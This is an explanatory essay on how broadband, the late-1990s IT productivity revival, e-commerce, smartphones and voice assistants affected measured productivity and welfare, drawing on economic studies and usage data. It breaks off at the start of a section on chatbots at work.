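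Broadband raised the productivity and pay of skilled workers and worsened the position of unskilled ones. The effect was modest. When broadband became available to another 10 percent of an area, skilled workers' pay there rose by about 0.2 percent. Akerman and colleagues found signs that broadband helped skilled staff with analysis and other non-routine work and replaced unskilled staff in routine tasks. The timing of the rollout makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the American county comparison, but it covers only Norway, a small, rich country with a well-educated workforce. Whether such effects last into the next generation is less clear. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank in Washington, describes a working paper in which Erlend Nordrum disputes the view that broadband made it harder for poorer Norwegians to move up.

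Some estimates of broadband's effect on whole economies were far larger. In a 2011 study of rich countries, Nina Czernich and colleagues estimated that 10 more broadband subscriptions per 100 people raised annual growth in income per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. The United States had about 27 subscriptions per 100 people in 2010, which would imply extra growth of 2.4 to 4 points a year. But income per person grew by less than 1 percent a year over that decade. The estimate is too high unless the economy would otherwise have shrunk nearly every year.

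### The productivity revival of 1995 to 2004

Information technology can raise national productivity in two ways that growth accounting measures separately. The first is through efficiency gains in the industries that produce it. If the producers of computers, chips and software account for 2.5 percent of the economy's output and their TFP rises by 20 percent a year, they add half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Economists infer those gains mainly from prices. When a computer of given power gets 20 percent cheaper while wages and material prices do not fall, its makers must be producing it more efficiently.

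The second way is through the firms that buy the equipment, whose purchases count as added capital. Any further gain, such as from reorganizing a warehouse around a new database, counts as TFP in the industries that use the technology.

In 2000, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who had earlier attributed the Solow paradox to the small stock of computers, applied this method to the revival. Labor productivity growth had risen from 1.5 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.6 percent in 1996–99. They attributed 0.45 percentage points of the rise to the use of information technology and about 0.26 to the production of computers and the chips inside them, together roughly two-thirds of the total. The yearly contribution from use had nearly doubled, contrary to Sichel's 1997 forecast.

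Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh repeated the exercise in 2008 with a longer record. Their results, in percentage points a year, were:

| Source of growth | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of information technology | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| Other capital | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| More skilled workforce | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| TFP in making information technology | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
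| TFP in the rest of the economy | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.49 | 2.70 | 2.50 |

U.S. labor productivity grew 1.21 percentage points a year faster in 1995–2000 than in the previous 22 years. Half of the increase (0.61 points) came from using more information technology, and a little over a quarter (0.33 points) came from producing it. Most of the remainder came from faster growth in total factor productivity in the rest of the economy.

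The 0.61 figure is less reliable than it looks, because growth accounting assumes that each piece of equipment earns a normal return and so credits a useless server with about as much as a useful one. Telecommunications companies spent heavily in those years on fiber-optic cable that carried no traffic for a long time. The economist Robert Gordon raised a different objection in 1999 and 2000, arguing that, after allowing for the business cycle, almost all of the speed-up was in the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. The 2001 recession was a good test of this view, because a cyclical gain should have vanished with the boom. Instead, growth stayed near 2.5 percent, and TFP outside the technology industries grew faster than before.

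No row in the table measures the web's effect. Productivity growth picked up in 1995 and 1996, when very few people used the internet at work, so the web can hardly have started the revival. It gave firms a reason to buy more computers, and it may have raised TFP in other industries later. But a large part of that later gain came from retailers and wholesalers, many of which had built their systems on barcodes, scanners and private data links that predated the web. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh's figures fit delayed gains from the personal computer at least as well as quick gains from the web.

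The revival faded in about 2004. John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, showed in 2015 that the slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008 and so was not simply a result of it. He found the slowdown in the industries that made information technology or used it intensively, the same ones that had driven the revival. If the housing bubble had distorted the figures, the slowdown should have shown up mainly in construction, real estate and finance.

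Fernald concluded that productivity growth had gone back to normal after a run of exceptional gains. A firm that moves its purchasing onto a network can cut its spare stock once. It keeps the benefit but can't repeat the improvement the next year. If changes like this raise a whole economy's output per hour by 10 percent over nine years, annual growth runs about 1.1 points faster during that time and then falls back, although the 10 percent gain remains. Slower progress in hardware added to the slowdown. Computer prices, adjusted for computing power, fell by roughly 30 percent a year in the late 1990s, about twice as fast as in the early 1990s, and then the decline slowed again.

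The productivity revival was large by the standards of rich countries. By 2004, US output per hour was about a tenth higher than it would have been on the 1973–95 trend. Amodei forecasts growth of 10 percent or more a year, which would require gains of that size every year.

### What forecasters expected of e-commerce

Consultancies expected the web to transform trade between companies much faster than it did. In a forecast that circulated widely in 1999, Forrester Research predicted that US businesses would trade $1.3 trillion with each other online in 2003, up from $43 billion in 1998. In early 2000 it predicted $2.7 trillion for 2004. In January 2000, Gartner forecast that worldwide online trade between companies would grow from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004, more than doubling every year.

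Most of what Forrester forecast as new business either existed already or did not arrive on time. The Census Bureau found that manufacturers shipped about $840 billion of goods ordered electronically in 2003 and that wholesalers sold nearly $400 billion, which together appear to match Forrester's first forecast. But the bureau included orders sent through electronic data interchange, the private networks that large companies had used since long before the web. These orders made up most of the wholesalers' electronic sales, and manufacturers' electronic trade, counted the same way, had already exceeded $700 billion in 1999. For 2004 even this broad count came to less than $2 trillion, well short of Forrester's $2.7 trillion. No official count exists to compare with Gartner's worldwide total of $7.29 trillion, but the United States had the largest online economy, which makes that figure very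 hard to believe.

The forecasters had assumed that companies would quickly move their purchasing to new online marketplaces. In February 2000, General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler announced a marketplace for car parts, later named Covisint. Suppliers saw it as a way for the carmakers to push down prices, and many already had working links to their customers. The carmakers had sold the business by early 2004. Forman and colleagues' figure of 12.6 percent reflects the same obstacle in the year the forecasters were writing. Nearly every large workplace was online, but few had rebuilt their purchasing around the internet.

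Sales to consumers grew slowly for much longer. Online orders made up 0.6 percent of retail sales at the end of 1999 and 1.0 percent a year later, according to the FRED series. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 17.1 percent, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). Online sales were $347.3 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026), which cites the bureau's November release. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) puts that at nearly 18 percent of retail sales. Online sales were 10.4 percent higher than a year earlier, while all retail sales had risen by 5.6 percent, so the online share was still growing thirty-one years after the web opened to commerce. The series leaves out online travel services, stockbrokers and ticket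 agencies, which the Census Bureau does not class as retailers, so it understates how much buying has moved to the web.

The economist Paul Krugman underestimated the internet. In a 1998 magazine article titled "Why Most Economists' Predictions Are Wrong", he predicted that its growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other. By about 2005, he wrote, it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's".

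Krugman's comparison of the internet to the fax machine can't be tested exactly, because nobody has measured the fax machine's effect on the economy. Some figures supported his prediction in 2005, the date he chose. Internet use at work had stalled between 2001 and 2003, online orders were only about 2.5 percent of retail sales, and the productivity revival had just ended. He was right that the number of users would stop growing quickly, as it had to once most people with a computer were online, but wrong to expect the economic effects to stop growing too. US newspapers' print advertising revenue fell from about $47 billion in 2005 to about $23 billion in 2010, as the recession cut budgets and advertisers moved to the web. Much of that revenue went to other companies, however, and output per hour across the economy was still growing at roughly its pre-1995 pace.

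## The smartphone, 2007 to 2020, and the question of unmeasured output

US productivity was already growing slowly when Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007. Users operated it by touching the screen, and from July 2008 they could add programs from Apple's App Store. The first Android phones went on sale that autumn. Smartphones then spread about twice as fast as office computers had, but output per hour grew no faster than it had before the web. Some economists concluded that the productivity gains were real and that statisticians had missed them.

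### Half of American adults in five and a half years

The surveys in Pew Research Center's *Mobile phone ownership* found that 35 percent of US adults owned a smartphone in May 2011. The share reached 51 percent in January 2013, 68 percent in July 2015, 81 percent in February 2019 and 91 percent in June 2025. It passed half five and a half years after the first iPhone, and nearly eleven years after business users began carrying BlackBerry phones with email in 2002.

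An S-curve with a ceiling of 92 percent, a speed of 0.33 and a midpoint in mid-2012 fits every figure in the series to within five percentage points. At that speed a technology takes about 13 years to go from a tenth of its ceiling to nine-tenths, compared with 26 years for computers at work. Home computers reached half of US households 19 years after the release of the IBM PC. A household counts as soon as one member has a computer, so the dates understate the difference in speed.

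Single readings in the Pew series are less reliable than the trend. They moved between 43 and 46 percent from February to December 2012, in no clear direction. Pew also switched from telephone interviews to web and mail in 2023, which may account for part of the rise from 85 percent in 2021 to 90 percent. The latest round covered 5,022 adults, with a margin of error of 1.9 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

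Smartphones spread quickly partly because most buyers were replacing a phone they already had. In September 2007, 76 percent of US adults owned a cellphone, so they had a number, a monthly bill and the habit of carrying a phone. The share of adults with a cellphone that was not a smartphone, calculated by subtraction, fell from 48 percent in May 2011 to 12 percent in February 2021. Carriers lowered the upfront price of a smartphone and recovered the difference through two-year contracts. The network was the expensive part, and US carriers spent well over $20 billion a year on it during the 2010s.

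The rest of the world followed closely. The UN's International Telecommunication Union counted about 4 mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people worldwide in 2007, 12 in 2010 and 75 in 2019. Some people have two subscriptions, so the share of people online by phone was lower.

### The missing $3 trillion

Between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, US labor productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Both dates are close to peaks of the business cycle, so the deep recession in between does not distort the average much. If the smartphone had raised productivity growth within five years, as Amodei expects AI to do, the rise should have appeared by about 2012, but it had not appeared by 2019.

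The slowdown in US labor productivity growth began two or three years before the iPhone, so the smartphone did not cause it. University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson measured the slowdown in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). The 2016 working paper version reported that labor productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to the autumn of 2015. Syverson compounded the difference, 0.381 percent a quarter, over 43 quarters and found that output would have been 17.8 percent higher without the slowdown. A more cautious calculation for the whole economy gave 15 percent, or $2.7 trillion a year ($8,400 per American). The published article puts the missing output at $3 trillion or more.

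Several economists thought much of this output existed but had not been counted. People spent a lot of time but little money on the phones and services that spread fastest after 2004. In *Does the Conventional Wisdom About Productivity Need To Be Reconsidered?*, a 2017 magazine symposium, Martin Feldstein of Harvard questioned both the slow long-run growth of productivity and its recent drop. He thought the official average growth rate of 2.0 percent a year over sixty years might be a substantial underestimate.

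### How statisticians count a free service

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces. If a pizza chain sells $500 million of pizza and pays a map app $10 million for advertising, statisticians count the $500 million as final output. They do not add the $10 million, because advertising, like flour, is a cost that the chain recovers in the price of its pizza. People who use the app to find their way home pay nothing, so GDP does not include their benefit.

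Phones also replaced things people used to buy. A family that once bought a $200 camera every few years may now take better pictures with a phone it would have bought anyway. Camera sales fall, and the better pictures enter real output only if statisticians treat the phone as an improved product and lower its measured price. Even then, the correction hardly affects US GDP if the phone comes from abroad, because it raises both measured consumption and measured imports, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

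Rachel Soloveichik and Leonard Nakamura proposed treating ads as payment in kind, so that a user "buys" a video by watching the commercials. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) finds that applying this method to newspapers and broadcasting as well as websites raises the level of GDP by about 0.5 percent. The method changes productivity growth by less than a hundredth of a percentage point a year, because advertising has long been a small and fairly stable share of the economy.

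The three economists also doubted that the remaining benefit belongs in a productivity figure. GDP includes the soccer ball a parent buys but not the time the parent spends playing with a child. They saw an evening on Facebook as similar, because the household buys an internet connection and adds its own time to produce something it enjoys. Americans aged 15 and over spend only about 15 percent of their time working, so a technology that improves the other 85 percent can make people much better off while output per hour of work stays the same.

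### Whether the error grew

Statisticians also missed a lot before 2004. Byrne and colleagues point out that VCRs and cellphones entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, by which time their prices had already fallen by about 80 percent. In the 1990s the Boskin Commission, a group of economists advising the US Senate, estimated that missed improvements in quality added at least half a percentage point a year to measured inflation.

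An error of constant size cannot explain a slowdown. If statisticians missed 0.5 points of growth every year, then true growth was 3.3 percent from 1995 to 2004 and 1.8 percent afterwards, still a drop of 1.5 points. For the slowdown to be an illusion, the error would have had to grow from 0.5 points to 2.0.

Byrne and colleagues tested whether unmeasured output had grown. Published labor productivity growth in the business sector was 3.26 percent a year in 1995–2004 and 1.44 percent in 2004–14, a drop of 1.82 points. They recalculated both periods with prices that better reflected improvements in computers, communications equipment and software. Growth rose to 3.64 percent in the earlier period and 1.63 percent in the later one, widening the drop to 2.01 points. The correction was larger for the earlier period because the United States then made much more of the equipment. Computers and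 communications equipment fell from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014.

They then adjusted for the other factors they could quantify. Adding uncounted business investment made the slowdown larger again. Accounting for faster internet connections, the greater variety of goods online, the fracking boom and errors in measuring imports narrowed it by about 0.2 points in total. After all the adjustments, the slowdown was slightly larger than in the published data. The economists acknowledge that some of these adjustments are rough guesses. But productivity growth also slowed in retailing, wholesaling and manufacturing, where measurement is relatively good, and in about two-thirds of industries overall.

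Syverson examined the question by comparing countries instead of using US price data. If uncounted digital services were behind the slowdown, it should have been largest in the countries that used or produced the most digital technology. Productivity growth fell in 29 of the 30 rich countries for which he had figures (Spain was the exception), from an average of 2.58 percent a year to 1.38 percent. The size of the fall had no relation to the share of households with broadband, and almost none to the size of the technology industries once he left out Ireland. The broadband figures date from 2007, so they are only a proxy for later smartphone use. The test would also miss an error that was the same size in every country, but that error would have had to be just as large where far fewer households were online.

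Syverson also collected other researchers' estimates of what the internet was worth to its users beyond what they paid. Most, brought forward to 2015, came to between $17 billion and $132 billion a year, under 5 percent of the missing output. The highest estimate came from valuing people's time. Syverson priced the average person's 10.8 daily hours of leisure at the average after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour, added disposable income, and took 3 percent of the total as the benefit of the internet. This gave $3,850 a year for each person with broadband at home. Excluding people who already had broadband in 2004, the total was $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output. However, most of the underlying research measured home broadband before smartphones were common, so it may have missed some of what people gained from having the internet on their phones.

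His calculation for the technology industries does not depend on such estimates. Computer makers, software, telecommunications, media and web companies together made up 7.7 percent of GDP in 2004. If they had produced all the missing output, their real output per worker would have risen by 363 percent in 11 years. In durable goods manufacturing, which led the 1995–2004 revival, the rise was 83 percent.

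Syverson's last test used the national accounts, in which total income should equal total output. Measured income exceeded measured output after 2004, which is consistent with companies paying people to make things they gave away. But the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and the extra income went to profits while the share going to employees fell. The test is weak in any case, because a firm that pays engineers to build a free service also earns less profit, so total income need not rise.

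Syverson called his results suggestive, and they do not rule out measurement errors for particular products. Many economists accepted the argument. In a poll of leading economists by the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, Daron Acemoglu of MIT saw no compelling evidence that mismeasurement had worsened. His colleague David Autor thought mismeasurement surely existed but was very unlikely to be the main explanation.

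### Paying people to give up Facebook

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, tried to measure the uncounted benefit directly. They offered people a choice between keeping a free service and giving it up for a fixed period in return for a sum of money that varied from person to person. The median value is the sum at which half of the users would give up the service. In some experiments the offer was real, and participants got paid only if they stayed off the service. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month.

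For whole categories of service the researchers relied on a survey in which nobody had to give anything up. Wladawsky-Berger (2019) listed the median sums that people wanted in 2017 for going without each category for a year:

| Service | Sum for a year | Equivalent per month |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | $1,461 |
| Email | $8,414 | $701 |
| Maps | $3,648 | $304 |
| Video | $1,173 | $98 |
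| Online shopping | $842 | $70 |
| Social media | $322 | $27 |
| Music | $168 | $14 |
| Messaging | $155 | $13 |

The figure for search engines alone, multiplied by roughly 250 million American adults, comes to about $4.4 trillion a year, more than all the missing output. But Google opened in 1998, and most internet users already relied on search engines by 2004. Only the increase in their value since then could help explain the slowdown, and a survey from 2016 and 2017 cannot measure that increase.

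The figure is also hard to take literally, since it is about 40 percent of the average American's disposable income at the time. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), called it hard to believe. In MIT News' *Facebook is free, but should it count toward GDP anyway?*, Collis suggested that the answers are so high because people have in mind their use of search and email at work as well as at home. Someone who thinks that losing email would mean losing their job will name a very large sum, but the value of that work is already in GDP.

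People also ask far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. BloombergQuint's *Facebook Users Want to Be Paid a Lot to Quit* (2018) reports a survey in which almost half of Facebook users would pay nothing for it, but many demanded a lot to stop using it. The column describes both answers as partly protests, the first against a new charge and the second against an offer to take something away. The true value probably lies between the two answers, but neither question is enough to determine it.

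Brynjolfsson reported in slides presented at the International Monetary Fund that experiments with real payments often gave higher values than hypothetical questions did, so the hypothetical questions may not have inflated the answers. The median Facebook user's valuation of $48 a month comes to $576 a year, but the survey's median for all social media together was $322. Part of the difference may come from including people who hardly use social media, and multiplying a one-month value by twelve may not give the value of a full year.

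The answers also depend on what other people use. In the Netherlands, where nearly everyone used WhatsApp, people valued it at 536 euros a month. An American with friends on several messaging services loses much less by quitting one. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that US college students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if others stayed, but would pay $28 on average to have everyone leave, including themselves. For some social media, the sum a person demands to quit may partly measure the harm of being left out, which would make it a poor measure of the service's contribution to welfare.

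*The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same group, gives better evidence on growth. It used experiments with nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries to value ten popular digital goods at more than $2.5 trillion a year, about 6 percent of those countries' combined GDP. If none of that value had existed in 2004, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, equal to a fifth of the US slowdown.

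The strongest number on the other side comes from *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), which proposes extending GDP to include the benefits of new and free goods. The paper estimates that improvements in smartphones added about 0.63 points a year to welfare growth, or two-fifths of the slowdown, and that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 points. But 0.63 is close to the half a point or more that the Boskin Commission thought statisticians were already missing in the 1990s, when cellphones, VCRs and personal computers were improving. The two estimates cover different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the smartphone's uncounted benefit replaced earlier uncounted benefits.

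The value people place on free digital services can fall as well as rise. Collis told BRINK, in *How Do You Capture the Economic Value of Free Digital Services*, that people's valuation of Facebook had fallen a lot since 2016. If economists added Facebook to output at its measured value, that decline would lower growth.

### Phones inside firms

Workers also used smartphones on the job, and any gain from this should have shown up in ordinary statistics as higher sales or fewer hours. Irene Bertschek and Thomas Niebel, economists at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, looked for such a gain in German firms by comparing each firm's labor productivity with the share of its employees who had mobile internet access.

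Bertschek and Niebel found that firms where more employees had mobile internet access were more productive. This could mean that successful firms hand out more phones, much as German employers had given pencils to better-paid staff. To test whether access itself raised productivity, they used instrumental variables, a method that relies on some outside influence on how many employees get access that should not affect productivity in any other way. In *Mobile and More Productive?* (2013), which covers 2,460 firms in 2010, the link disappeared under this test. In the 2016 version, which covers 2,143 firms in 2014, the test suggested that mobile access did raise productivity.

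Firms may have needed those four years to learn what mobile access was good for. But the two samples differ, each covers a single year, and the conclusion depends on the outside influence having affected productivity only through mobile access. The later result makes a gain within firms plausible, but it does not show that the gain was large enough to raise the national average.

Bertschek and Niebel described firms' use of fast mobile internet as still at a relatively early stage in 2014, when more than half of American adults already owned a smartphone. Personal computers, by contrast, had spread through offices before homes. Employers bought them for work, while people bought their own smartphones and used them largely in their free time.

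People also used smartphones during working hours. Syverson raised the possibility, which he called very speculative, that people were spending more of their paid time on social networks. This would reduce their measured output per hour, while GDP would leave out their added enjoyment. But the time lost would have had to increase every year to hold down productivity growth for a decade.

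## Voice assistants, 2011 to 2026

Apple released Siri with the iPhone 4S in October 2011. Users held down a button and asked for the weather or told the phone to text a friend. In November 2014 Amazon began selling the Echo, a speaker whose assistant, Alexa, responded to spoken requests from across a room. Google launched its Assistant in 2016 and put it in a speaker, Google Home, that autumn. All three took requests in plain language, as Bill Gates later expected agents to do. MIT Technology Review (2016) named conversational interfaces one of the year's ten breakthrough technologies. Millions of people bought the speakers but used them mostly for music, lights, timers and the weather.

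### Ownership stalled at about a third

Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026) gives ten yearly figures for smart speaker ownership among Americans aged 12 and over. The share rose from 7 percent in 2017 to 18 percent in 2018, 23 percent in 2019, 27 percent in 2020 and 33 percent in 2021, then stayed between 33 and 36 percent until 2025.

In the same survey, smartphone ownership was 10 percent in 2009, 14 percent in 2010 and 31 percent in 2011. Smart speaker ownership looked about as promising after three readings, but four years after passing 30 percent it was at 35 percent, while smartphone ownership had reached 71 percent over the same interval.

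Smart speaker ownership rose to 39 percent in January 2026, though half of that year's 2,050 respondents came from a panel that was not randomly sampled. A month later, Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) reported 35 percent among adults, so the rise may not be real.

Forecasters had expected smart speakers to spread faster. *He Is Just Like Me* (Garg and Sengupta, 2020) cited industry reports that more than half of US households would have one between 2020 and 2022. In August 2026, the research firm Parks Associates found that half of US households with internet access owned a smart speaker or smart display (Advanced Television, *AI redefining the smart speaker market*, 2026). On that fairly generous definition, the forecast came true at least four years late. Forecasts of how much people would use voice input were off by far more.

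### The forecast that half of all searches would be spoken

For years, marketing articles predicted that half of all searches would be by voice by 2020, and many credited the measurement company comScore. The figure came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In September 2014, he said Baidu expected half of queries to use “speech or images” within five years, VentureBeat (2014) reported. At the time, one in ten Baidu queries came by voice.

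The search marketing software company SISTRIX found that the investment analyst Mary Meeker had quoted Ng in her Internet Trends report. In November 2016 someone at a marketing conference tweeted that half of all searches would be voice searches by 2020 and credited comScore. Edit, a marketing agency, reprinted the tweet, and the pollster YouGov also attributed the forecast to comScore. When the search consultant Brodie Clark emailed comScore, the company replied that it had never published the figure and pointed him to Ng.

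By then, people repeating the forecast had left out its reference to images, its connection to Baidu and its original date. The connection to Baidu mattered because typing Chinese on a phone is slower than typing English, which gives people in China more reason to speak. Marketers had little incentive to check a number that helped them sell advice on voice search.

Search companies publish no regular count of voice queries, so nobody can say exactly how wrong Ng's forecast was. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2016 that 20 percent of queries in its mobile app in the United States came by voice. *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020*, an article by the marketing agency ICS-digital, puts voice's share of all searches at about 13 percent in 2019 but names no source. It also cites an Adobe survey in which 48 percent of consumers used voice for web searches. The survey figure measures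 how many people used voice, while Ng's forecast concerned how much they would use it. If 48 percent of people spoke a quarter of their searches and everyone searched equally often, voice would account for 12 percent of all searches.

### What people asked for

Smart speakers log each command, and owners can download the logs. Frank Bentley and colleagues (2018) collected the logs of 88 homes with a Google Home, covering 65,499 commands over an average of 110 days. The median household gave 4.1 commands a day, according to Brause and Blank's *Externalized Domestication*. Music accounted for 40 percent of commands, and information requests accounted for 17 percent. Over time, people gave longer commands on some subjects but rarely tried new subjects.

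Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues (2019) added the logs of 82 Alexa owners, who gave 193,665 commands between May 2015 and August 2017, and interviews with 19 users. The most common uses were music, hands-free search and controlling devices such as lights. Device control made up about 17 percent of Alexa commands and 10 percent of Google Home commands. Mozilla, whose researchers took part, reported an average of 18.2 commands a day for Alexa and 23.2 for Google Home, counting only days when people used the device. Averaged over all homes and days, the 65,499 Google commands come to about 6.8 a day, so many speakers must have sat unused for days at a time.

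The 2019 paper does not independently confirm the 2018 one, because its Google logs contain the same 65,499 commands. Bentley's team ranked music first and Ammari's ranked search first, presumably because they categorized the commands differently.

A newer and larger collection shows little change. *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions* (Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie, 2024) describes 627,978 logged interactions from 173 Google Assistant users, covering roughly 2021 to 2023. About 393,000 were spoken commands. The table gives percentages of commands. Its older figure for lights and other devices comes from Ammari's paper.

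| Type of command | Google Home, 2016–17 | Google Assistant, 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Music and other audio | 40 | 40 |
| Lights and other home devices | about 10 | 27 |
| Alarms and timers | 6 | 6 |
| Weather | 6 | 5 |

Simple factual questions, such as what sound a dinosaur makes, made up another 5 percent in the newer logs. That figure is hard to compare with Bentley's 17 percent for information, because Bentley's category probably covered more kinds of request.

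Trippas and colleagues grouped the interactions into sessions, which ended after 15 minutes of inactivity. Fifty-five percent of sessions had one recorded interaction, and 14 percent had four or more. The assistant drew an answer from a web page in fewer than 2 percent of sessions. The users were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, about two-thirds of them men, so they do not represent all owners. People who sign up for online research probably use the device more adventurously than most owners.

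Of these users, 85 percent were at least slightly satisfied with the assistant. A speaker mattered a great deal to some owners. One of the 12 people Brause and Blank interviewed had installed a speaker for an 89-year-old friend who often fell, so that she could call him for help from the floor.

None of this is a reason to expect an effect on productivity. Most of the smart speakers in the newer study were in bedrooms, living rooms and kitchens, and only about 6 percent were in work offices. Turning on a light by voice at home does not raise output per hour worked.

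### Amazon's losses and voice shopping

Amazon sold Echo speakers at or below cost and expected to earn the money back when people used them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that the devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, including over $5 billion in 2018 and over $6 billion in 2019 (reprinted by Kanebridge News as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*). Business Insider reported that losses were on track to reach $10 billion in 2022, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Alexa Is a 'Colossal Failure'*.

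The losses are for Alexa's whole division, which also made Kindle readers and Ring doorbells, both profitable, and a household robot that cost more than $1 billion to develop.

Amazon justified the spending with an internal measure called "downstream impact", which estimated how much more customers spent with the company after buying a device. The measure worked for the Kindle, whose owners go on to buy e-books, but it worked badly for the Echo. It also let teams count the same money twice. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Amazon's Prime subscription program, both teams could claim part of the subscription.

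Shopping was supposed to supply much of Alexa's income. Former employees on the Alexa shopping team told the Journal that it never brought in meaningful revenue. In 2018 the news site The Information reported that only about 2 percent of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice so far that year. Amazon told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but would not say how often or how much they bought. Both figures could be right if Amazon counted adding an item to a shopping list, or making a single purchase, as shopping.

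Customers mostly used Alexa to set alarms and check the weather, which cost Amazon money and earned it nothing. One former senior employee worried that the company had hired 10,000 people and "built a smart timer". Fortune (2022) reported that the devices division would take the largest share of about 10,000 layoffs that November. Amazon disputes this criticism and points to the hundreds of millions of its devices in use.

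### Why use stayed shallow

Slow input was not the problem. *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (Sherry Ruan and colleagues, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which people entered short messages on a phone, in English and in Mandarin. Speech was nearly three times faster than the touchscreen keyboard. People made fewer errors while speaking than while typing, but left slightly more in the finished text. The conditions were ideal, with no television on or children talking.

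Entering words is a small part of most tasks, however, and speech is a slow way to get a list of choices back. Someone shopping for a kettle might save ten seconds by speaking the request instead of typing it. If the voice assistant then reads out ten products at 15 words each, listening takes about a minute at normal talking speed, whereas on a screen the person could rule out most of them at a glance.

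People also had trouble learning what the assistants could do. A speaker has no menu, so its owner has to guess or remember the commands, much as computer users did before the graphical interface. Garg and Sengupta describe earlier research in which people with visual impairments struggled to discover commands and people with memory loss struggled to recall them. In another study, of phone assistants, people expected far more than they got, fell back on a few simple requests and sometimes gave up.

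Amazon let outside companies write add-on programs for Alexa, called skills. *Examining user reviews of conversational systems* (2020) found that about 87 percent of skills had fewer than 50 reviews. Few users write reviews, so this is only weak evidence that people ignored the skills. Google's decision to drop 17 little-used Assistant functions is stronger evidence, because Google could see how often people used them. The dropped functions included sending an email and rescheduling a calendar event by voice. Voices, a marketplace for voice actors, suggested that many users had not known these functions existed until Google announced the cuts.

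Errors also discouraged people from trying complicated tasks. About 7 percent of the interactions that Trippas and colleagues collected were voice commands that the software failed to recognize. In Ammari's logs, commands that the device misunderstood or picked up by mistake came to 11 percent for Alexa and 17 percent for Google Home, although the two companies record errors differently. If each spoken step succeeds 90 percent of the time, a five-step task gets through without a mistake only 59 percent of the time. Mistakes in complicated tasks can also be more trouble to fix, since a wrong order has to be returned, while a wrong song is only a small annoyance.

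The last explanation is that few services could be used entirely by voice. A smart speaker could start a song or switch off a lamp on its own, but booking a trip meant comparing options, logging in and paying, usually on a phone. The table gives this explanation some support. Between the two sets of logs, the share of commands for lights and other home devices, which a voice command can complete, rose from about 10 to 27 percent. The samples differ, so some of the rise may reflect who took part. The explanations are also hard to separate, because a task with several steps gives the software more chances to mishear and the user more commands to remember.

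### New assistants in old speakers

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, handle loosely worded requests much better than the older software did, so remembering the exact command matters less. However, even a better model can't complete a purchase unless the shop's systems allow it. Amazon announced a rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025, at $19.99 a month or free with a Prime subscription. According to a 2026 post on longform.social, a personal site, Alexa+ was by then open to everyone in the United States, and British customers had been getting early access since 19 March. Google said in March 2025 that its Gemini assistant would replace Google Assistant on most phones, and it later extended the plan to speakers. Apple's website still listed several promised Siri features, including the ability to act across apps, as “in development”.

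The relaunch had not revived sales by the spring. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026), published in May, forecast a 6 percent fall in shipments of smart speakers and displays in 2026. A year earlier, the firm had forecast modest growth. The reasons it gave for the decline included weak demand, longer gaps between replacements and competition from phone assistants.

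Speaker sales are a poor measure of how much people use the new assistant, since many owners can get it on a speaker they already have. Amazon said that people with early access talked to Alexa+ two to three times as often as they had to the old version. Those people had chosen to try it, and they probably talked to it more partly out of curiosity. For the median household in Bentley's logs, the same increase would bring the total to 8 to 12 commands a day.

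## Chatbots since November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free web page on 30 November 2022. People could ask for things in ordinary words, as they could with Alexa, but ChatGPT answered in text they could skim, correct and paste into their work. That made it useful at an office desk, where hardly anyone had a smart speaker. Google, Anthropic and others soon offered their own chatbots. Economists group them under generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or computer code on request.

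### Use at work

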